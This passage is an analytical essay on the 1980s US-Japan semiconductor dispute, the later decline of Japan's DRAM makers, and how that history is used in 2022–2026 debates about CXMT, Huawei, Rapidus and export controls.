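The SIA defended the agreement in Tech Monitor, arguing that American law required action against dumping, that the country would have lost its chip industry if it had done nothing, and that no critic had proposed anything better. Industry officials later said that higher EPROM prices had given Intel the money to develop its microprocessors, and some thought that several large American firms would otherwise have gone bankrupt. Andrew Grove of Intel also believed that pressure to buy American had led Japanese computer makers to adopt Intel's chips.

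These claims are difficult to test, but the agreement very likely helped Micron. The company had been in serious trouble in 1985, and its sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. The computer boom would have increased those sales anyway, but as a memory specialist Micron also benefited from higher prices. The agreement probably helped keep an American company in the memory business, but it did not bring back those that had left. In 1989 several American companies planned a joint DRAM producer, U.S. Memories, but the plan collapsed within a year because too few computer makers would invest or promise to buy its chips.

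The wider American recovery happened mostly outside memory. Langlois and Steinmueller give the most weight to a shift in demand towards products in which American firms already specialised. Between 1988 and 1994, world sales of integrated circuits on the open market rose from $41.3 billion to $91.5 billion. Sales of microprocessors and related chips more than tripled, from about $7 billion (17 percent of the total) to $24 billion (26 percent). Memory sales also grew strongly, but a microprocessor maker with a popular design faced much less price competition than a memory maker did, and by 1994 Intel was the world's largest chip company.

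American firms also did well in custom logic, chips designed for a particular customer or task. The mid-1980s were the industry's worst years but also its most fertile period for new companies, most of them in this field. Many later had no factories and paid specialist manufacturers to make their designs, so they did not need long-term bank loans to build plants. Older firms improved their production. American chipmakers' average yield rose from 60 percent in 1986 to 84 percent in 1991, and Japanese firms' from 75 to 93 percent.

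Langlois and Steinmueller nevertheless count the agreement among the main causes of the recovery, along with the change in demand and the stronger yen. Irwin thinks the agreement contributed little. The growth figures support Irwin's view, unless Intel's survival depended on the EPROM money.

In his review of *Chip War*, Flamm criticises Miller for crediting the revival of the 1990s to Micron, when other kinds of chip accounted for most of the growth. Sales figures support this criticism, since Micron sold $2.5 billion of DRAMs in the boom year of 1995, about a quarter of Intel's total sales in 1994. Flamm also faults Miller for saying little about the effects of trade policy, and even less about SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American companies founded in 1987. The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year to SEMATECH, and the members together contributed the same amount.

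SEMATECH's members planned to develop advanced production methods together but could not agree on what to share, so it turned to helping American makers of chip equipment. Flamm credits it with later helping to coordinate research across the industry, which cut the time between generations of equipment from three years to two. He notes that chip innovation sped up after 1994. This could explain part of America's strength later in the decade, but the recovery had begun before SEMATECH produced many results.

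### Korea's bet

Korean firms spent nearly $1.2 billion to enter the chip market in 1984 and 1985, and their factories opened in the middle of the slump. In 1986 they produced only $336 million worth of chips. They stayed in the market and benefited when prices rose in 1988, because the US-Japan agreement did not restrict their output. They also recruited many Korean engineers who had trained in the United States. By 1993 Samsung was the world's largest maker of memory chips.

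Korea's industrial groups also invested through losses, and they beat the Japanese makers, which complicates the lesson that patient capital leads to waste. Their success doesn't prove that patient capital works, either, because they were lucky to enter the market shortly before the American and Japanese governments pushed up DRAM prices.

### Why the Japanese firms fell behind

Miller attributes the decline to cheap loans, which he says had accustomed Japanese chipmakers to investing without discipline. One difficulty with this explanation is that the five Japanese firms among the ten largest DRAM makers still had nearly half of the group's sales in 1996, twelve years after the building boom, according to figures from Langlois and Steinmueller.

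| DRAM sales, $ billion | 1995 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Japanese firms | 17.2 | 11.0 | −36% |
| Three Korean firms | 13.0 | 8.4 | −35% |
| Two American firms | 5.7 | 3.2 | −44% |

The price crash of 1996 hit the Japanese, the Koreans and Micron hard, and the Japanese no harder than the Koreans. Yet the Koreans and Micron came out of the slump that followed in better shape than the Japanese.

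Tighter credit may be one cause of the decline. Share and land prices in Japan collapsed after 1990 and left the banks with bad loans. If the chipmakers had depended on bank lending, they should have suffered soon afterwards, but Chuma and Hashimoto (2008), in *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization*, find little effect before 1995. The chip sales of Hitachi and NEC grew by about 10 percent a year from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, as fast as the world DRAM market. Sales are an imperfect test, since a firm can keep selling chips for some years from factories it has already built. Tighter credit may have hurt more after 1996, when the chipmakers were losing money and the banks were in crisis.

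The rising yen hurt Japanese memory makers. A chip sold for $10 brought in ¥2,400 in 1985 but only about ¥1,060 in mid-1993. The Korean won also lost value against the yen over the long run, which helped Samsung. But the yen stopped its long climb against the dollar after 1995, just as the Japanese firms' sales turned down, so the exchange rate cannot fully explain their decline.

Personal computers had by then become a huge market for DRAMs, and PC makers wanted cheap memory, which Micron was very good at supplying. A finished wafer costs about the same however many chips are on it, so smaller chips cost less to make. By 1996 NEC had shrunk its 16-megabit DRAM to 71 percent of the area of its 1991 version. Micron's smallest that year was 28 percent of the area of NEC's 1991 version, so Micron could get about two and a half times as many chips from a wafer as NEC could. People in the Japanese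 industry called this the "Micron shock".

Production speed also mattered more as DRAM prices fell faster. According to Chuma and Hashimoto, the price of a bit of DRAM fell to a fifth between 1985 and 1995, or about 15 percent a year. In the next decade it fell to one 250th, or more than 40 percent a year. If the price halves in a year, a chip loses 11 percent of its value in 60 days and less than 6 percent in 30. Samsung cut its production time for a 64-megabit DRAM from 90 days in early 1996 to just over 30 in late 1998, when Japanese firms still needed 60 or more.

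The trade agreement may have contributed to this slowness. In the early 1990s, when restricted supply made DRAMs easy to sell, American chipmakers ran down their stocks of finished and half-finished chips, but Japanese firms did not. Most of the Japanese firms also built factories abroad under government guidance, and later closed or gave up all of them. Chuma and Hashimoto call these investments reckless by today's standards. The factories are some of the better evidence for Miller's view that the firms invested badly, but the firms built them because of trade politics as well as easy money.

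Newer generations of memory were also harder to make, and Japanese companies were slow to use their own inventions. In the late 1980s NEC developed a way to roughen the surface of a memory cell so that it holds more charge. Micron put the technique into its 64-megabit chips in 1997, a year before NEC did. Micron eventually held 823 related American patents, Samsung 119, and NEC 47.

Hashimoto had been a research director at Hitachi, which may be why the study credits Japanese firms with superior technology and blames their organisation. The study presents Elpida, the memory company that Hitachi and NEC formed from their DRAM businesses in 1999, as an example of a Japanese firm that had repaired its manufacturing system. Elpida still failed, so the study's remedy of better manufacturing was evidently not enough to save it.

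Fujitsu left the commodity DRAM business in 1998, Toshiba in 2001 and Mitsubishi Electric in 2002. Elpida was then the only Japanese maker. It filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2012, and Micron bought it the following year.

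## What the episode is used to argue about state-backed AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Miller published *Chip War* in October 2022, days before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Since then, American writers have mostly used the Japanese case to predict that China will waste its money or to argue about tariffs. Chinese writers have used it to argue that persistence works and that a country should not give in to Washington.

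### Predictions of waste

Miller applied the lesson to China himself. In a September 2022 interview, *The cutthroat race to build cutting-edge chips* (Lee, 2022), he said that massive investment can always win market share in chips but can't always produce advanced technology or profitable firms. Around mid-2023, he went further in Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, saying that hardly any of the Japanese firms had made money and that China was repeating their mistake of putting market share before profit.

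This overstates the Japanese losses, since memory makers earned large profits in 1988 and the five leading groups stayed profitable as whole companies even in the slump. Miller's doubts about China rest partly on better evidence, which does not depend on the Japanese case. He told Lee that Chinese subsidies had clearly added capacity but that their effect on advanced technology was mixed. A few companies had come close to the frontier, while others had failed or were outright scams.

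Feng Zhaokui, a Chinese specialist on Japan who toured its chip factories in 1984, also worries about waste but draws nearly the opposite lesson from Japan, which he sees as a model of well-directed investment. In *Lessons from My Experience of Japan's Chip Industry*, Feng (2023) recalls factories with more than 200 production steps, where a mistake in any one could ruin the chips. He concludes that money should go only to teams skilled enough to use it, and he warns Chinese local governments against rushing into duplicate projects.

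In *Varieties of overcapacity* (2026), the newsletter writer advaitcore draws a similar contrast from the history of MITI. In the 1950s and 1960s, MITI officials disliked price wars and so pushed companies to merge, whereas Chinese local governments each finance their own firms in the same industries. But MITI's preference for mergers did not prevent a glut in memory chips, where at least six Japanese firms were competing by the 1980s.

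### Arguments for persistence

The Chinese news site Phoenix (2026), in *A Trillion-Yuan Gamble on Semiconductors*, presents the history of memory chips as a series of endurance contests won by newcomers that invested more firmly. Japan outlasted the United States, then Korea outlasted Japan. The article implies that China can now outlast Korea.

Some of the column's own evidence counts against its argument. In 2009 the Japanese government put ¥30 billion into Elpida and guaranteed another ¥100 billion of its financing, but the company went bankrupt three years later with debts of ¥448 billion. A history that focuses on the winners overstates how reliably endurance leads to success.

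He Pengyu, a researcher at Peking University, makes a more careful case for expansion in *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.* (January 2025). He argues that Japanese firms learned cheap mass production by making calculator chips, which American companies had neglected. They also developed a low-power circuit technology called CMOS for these chips, and later used both advantages in memory. He Pengyu wants China to expand its output of older types of chip in the same way, as a base for moving into advanced ones. He doesn't think money is enough, and criticises the rush of venture capital into Chinese chip start-ups around 2020.

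His evidence includes SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, whose quarterly revenue doubled between 2020 and 2024 while its net profit rose by 56 percent. He takes this as a sign of strength, and SMIC's factories were over 90 percent full. But the same figures mean that SMIC's profit margin fell by about a fifth, which gives some support to Miller's worry too.

### Warnings about Washington

In August 2022, just after Congress passed the CHIPS Act to subsidise American chipmaking, Chen Yan and Zhao Juecheng argued in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, that Washington was reusing measures it had used against Japan in the 1980s (*What the US-Japan "Semiconductor War" Teaches China*, 2022). They listed the 1986 Agreement, punitive tariffs and actions against individual companies, such as the 1982 arrest of Hitachi and Mitsubishi employees for allegedly stealing IBM technology.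 Chen had worked for a Mitsubishi company in Japan during the dispute. People in the industry told him that Japanese firms accepted American demands because they were confident they would stay ahead anyway.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes an all-out American campaign against a rising Japan in *US bullying trade tactics lead nowhere but to failure* (2023). Feng adds that the United States built up Korea and Taiwan as competitors to Japan. He Pengyu calls Japan's acceptance of the two chip agreements a strategic retreat and urges China not to restrict itself in the same way.

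These writers are right that Washington put heavy pressure on an economic competitor, but their case that this pressure caused Japan's decline is weaker. Japanese firms had 80 percent of the DRAM market in 1987, after the first agreement, and the price floors raised their profits. The agreement helped Korean firms, but Japanese companies also lost ground because their memory was too expensive to make for the personal-computer market. Feng and He Pengyu both acknowledge Japanese mistakes. When the *Global Times* claimed in January 2023 that the United States had brutally beaten down Japan's chip industry, Asia Times published a point-by-point reply that accepted some of the article's arguments but called others misleading.

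Americans disagree about whether the pressure achieved anything. Miller told Lee that tariffs had no appreciable effect on Japanese chipmakers and that American innovation worked instead. Paul Nadeau took a similar view in late 2022 in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*, crediting innovation, openness to foreign talent and the collapse of Japan's bubble economy. Miller's claim about tariffs is too strong, since American pressure helped raise memory prices, though the higher prices mostly benefited Japanese firms.

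Writers have also used the case to judge more recent trade policy. Compact's *What Trump Got Right About Reagan and Tariffs* treats Reagan's intervention as a respectable precedent, but criticises President Trump for relying too much on tariffs when Reagan had also funded the research consortium SEMATECH. The Diplomat's *The Case for a Taiwan-US Semiconductor Agreement* (2025) proposes a deal with Taiwan and looks back to the 1986 Agreement, which it describes as hardly reciprocal. Taiwan resembles 1980s Japan more than China does because Taiwan, like Japan, depends on American military support.

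Few of these comparisons are about AI chips. Of the eleven authors and outlets above that draw a lesson from Japan, nine write about chips or industrial policy in general, He Pengyu writes about older chips, and Phoenix writes about memory during the AI boom.

### CXMT and the memory boom

The closest present-day parallel to the Japanese memory makers is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM producer. According to a news report reposted by the blog climateerinvest (2026), the city of Hefei decided to create a DRAM maker after a state-backed Chinese company failed to buy Micron, and a national technology fund supported the project. Hefei's state investors together held about 37 percent of CXMT before it listed its shares, according to Phoenix. The company started with patents and millions of technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009,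 much as the Japanese industry had started with American licences.

CXMT lost more than 30 billion yuan between 2022 and 2024, and its accumulated losses stood at 36.7 billion yuan at the end of 2025. An official at Hefei's investment company said in 2024 that such projects might need several industry cycles to pay off. According to Phoenix, any private investor would have pulled out long before, which is plausible but hard to prove.

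Unlike the Japanese banks, which made loans, the city of Hefei owned shares in CXMT. The company therefore owed the city no interest in bad years, and the city stood to gain far more than a lender would if CXMT succeeded.

It succeeded in 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* that CXMT made a net profit of 54.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, on revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion). This profit exceeded the company's accumulated losses at the end of 2025. In July it raised 66.6 billion yuan in a Shanghai listing. At the end of the first week, its market value was 3.54 trillion yuan ($523 billion), according to Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026). At that price Hefei's stake was worth roughly a trillion yuan on paper, even allowing for the new shares. Government money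 helped CXMT enter the industry, but profits and private investors can now pay for much of its growth.

CXMT's market share is still modest, at 9 percent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Morgan Stanley estimates that it could have about 15 percent of world production capacity by 2028. Japanese firms already had nearly 30 percent of the market in 1978, before they overtook American firms.

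AI drove the boom that made CXMT profitable. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) attributes the memory shortage to AI systems that reason at length or work as agents, which use a lot of memory. The three leading producers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, have also moved production towards high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. This leaves less ordinary DRAM for everyone else. DRAM prices roughly quadrupled between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, according to *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026).

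CXMT's quarterly revenue rose about sevenfold in the year to the third quarter. If its own prices quadrupled, the quantity it sold grew only about 1.75 times, and higher prices account for most of the rise. At the old prices, that quarter's chips would have brought in about 30 billion yuan instead of 119 billion, and the difference of 89 billion is far more than the quarter's profit. A return to those prices would be a 75 percent fall, smaller than the 85 percent fall in the price of a 256K chip in 1985.

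CXMT has already survived one glut, which began when the world chip market moved from shortage to surplus in late 2022. But it was much smaller then and had investors who were prepared for losses. The people who bought its shares during the boom may be less patient than Hefei. Another glut is quite likely, because rivals are expanding too. In June 2026 the Korean government, Samsung and SK announced a plan that includes 800 trillion won, about $600 billion, for chip production in one region of the country.

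Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity, wants the United States to restrict exports to CXMT, a state-backed Chinese memory maker. Apple, Dell and HP have been considering CXMT's memory because of the shortage. He argues that their orders would help it become a global competitor in a market where companies can use capital to hurt their rivals. But CXMT was selling at a large profit in 2026, so it did not need state money to undercut anyone. His argument applies mainly to the next slump, when a company whose owners accept losses could keep producing while its competitors cut back.

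Keeping CXMT out of American products might not protect those competitors. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told Chen that Chinese memory makers could push down world prices just by taking sales in China from foreign firms. She also expects the remaining technology gap to be hard to close. CXMT is behind in HBM, the kind of memory that matters most for AI processors, and still has weaknesses in manufacturing yields and equipment. It can fund more development from its profits, but foreign governments block it from buying some equipment.

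### Huawei's AI processors

Money is even less of a constraint for Huawei, whose processors are China's main alternative to the American company Nvidia's. Huawei sells telephone-network equipment, as NEC did, so it too can support its chips with income from other products. But the Japanese firms could also license American technology and learn from American equipment, and American policy now aims to prevent Chinese firms from doing either. According to Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025), the United States works with its allies to restrict equipment sales and keep China at least two generations behind.

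Miller explained to Noahpinion why spending more would not quickly solve the equipment problem. The Dutch company ASML worked closely with its customers for three decades to develop its most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. Each machine has hundreds of thousands of components, so a copy would not work reliably if each component had even a very small failure rate.

Export controls have also given Chinese equipment makers more customers. Revenue at Naura, the largest of them, grew by about 50 percent a year from 2020, according to He Pengyu. *China's AI chips hit three walls* (Li, 2026) describes how Chinese chip designers are shifting effort towards memory, the connections between chips and the design of whole systems. This shift may allow Huawei to improve its AI systems without matching the most advanced foreign factories.

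AI chips also differ from DRAM in how easily customers can change supplier. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, point out that memory chips from Samsung and Micron are largely interchangeable, so a cheaper producer can take customers quickly. Nvidia's customers have written their programs for its software, CUDA, which makes switching expensive. Miller thinks the Japanese firms suffered because they had no comparable protection. CUDA makes it harder for a state-backed producer to win Nvidia's customers by cutting prices, although Chinese buyers may have to switch anyway if they can't get Nvidia chips.

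### Rapidus

Japan is using public money to return to advanced chipmaking. *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) describes Rapidus, a project in Hokkaido that aims to make 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation of processors and the kind that advanced AI systems need. Most Japanese factories make chips of 12 to 40 nanometres, which are several generations older. The government supports chip projects with subsidies, tax incentives and partnerships with private companies, and Rapidus also relies on help from foreign technology firms. *Chips in Japan* still identifies problems with Rapidus's financing, supply of skilled workers and technology.

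They argue that Mostek and other American firms left the memory business in the 1980s because they lacked the money to keep investing, while Japanese firms had the support of keiretsu finance. Mostek is a poor example, since it had a wealthy parent. Rapidus also differs from the Japanese firms of the 1980s because it is a new company with no established business to cover its losses.

### Two different trade conflicts

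American chipmakers had pushed for the conflict with Japan, but Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, shows that they joined the conflict with China reluctantly. The US government imposed 25 percent tariffs on Chinese chips in 2018 and began restricting sales to Huawei in 2019. The industry opposed both measures, although it shared some of the government's concerns. By then, American chip companies earned more than a third of their revenue from customers in China.

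Hao Min, a Chinese scholar whom Chen Yan and Zhao interviewed, thinks the SIA, the American chip industry's lobby, was behind both conflicts. Her evidence for the recent one is that the SIA supported the CHIPS Act. This doesn't contradict Bown's evidence, because the Act offered chipmakers subsidies, and an industry can welcome subsidies while opposing rules that lose it customers.

Washington also has less influence over China than it had over Japan. Bown and Wang think the United States could treat Japan so aggressively, despite their alliance, partly because Japan relied on it for military protection. In 1986 Japan agreed to encourage its companies to buy American chips. By contrast, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), the Chinese authorities did not let domestic AI companies buy some advanced chips even though American regulators had approved the sales.

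| | Japanese memory makers, 1980s | CXMT, 2026 | Huawei's AI processors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Banks, bonds and profits from other products | State investors at first, then profits and a share listing | Income from other products, with state support for the industry |
| Access to equipment | Could buy the best American equipment | Restricted | Restricted |
| Product | Commodity | Mostly commodity, behind in HBM | Differentiated, with software that ties in customers |
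| Relation to the United States | Ally | Rival | Rival |
| Did the US industry seek the conflict? | Yes | No, it opposed the measures of 2018 to 2020 | No, it opposed the measures of 2018 to 2020 |
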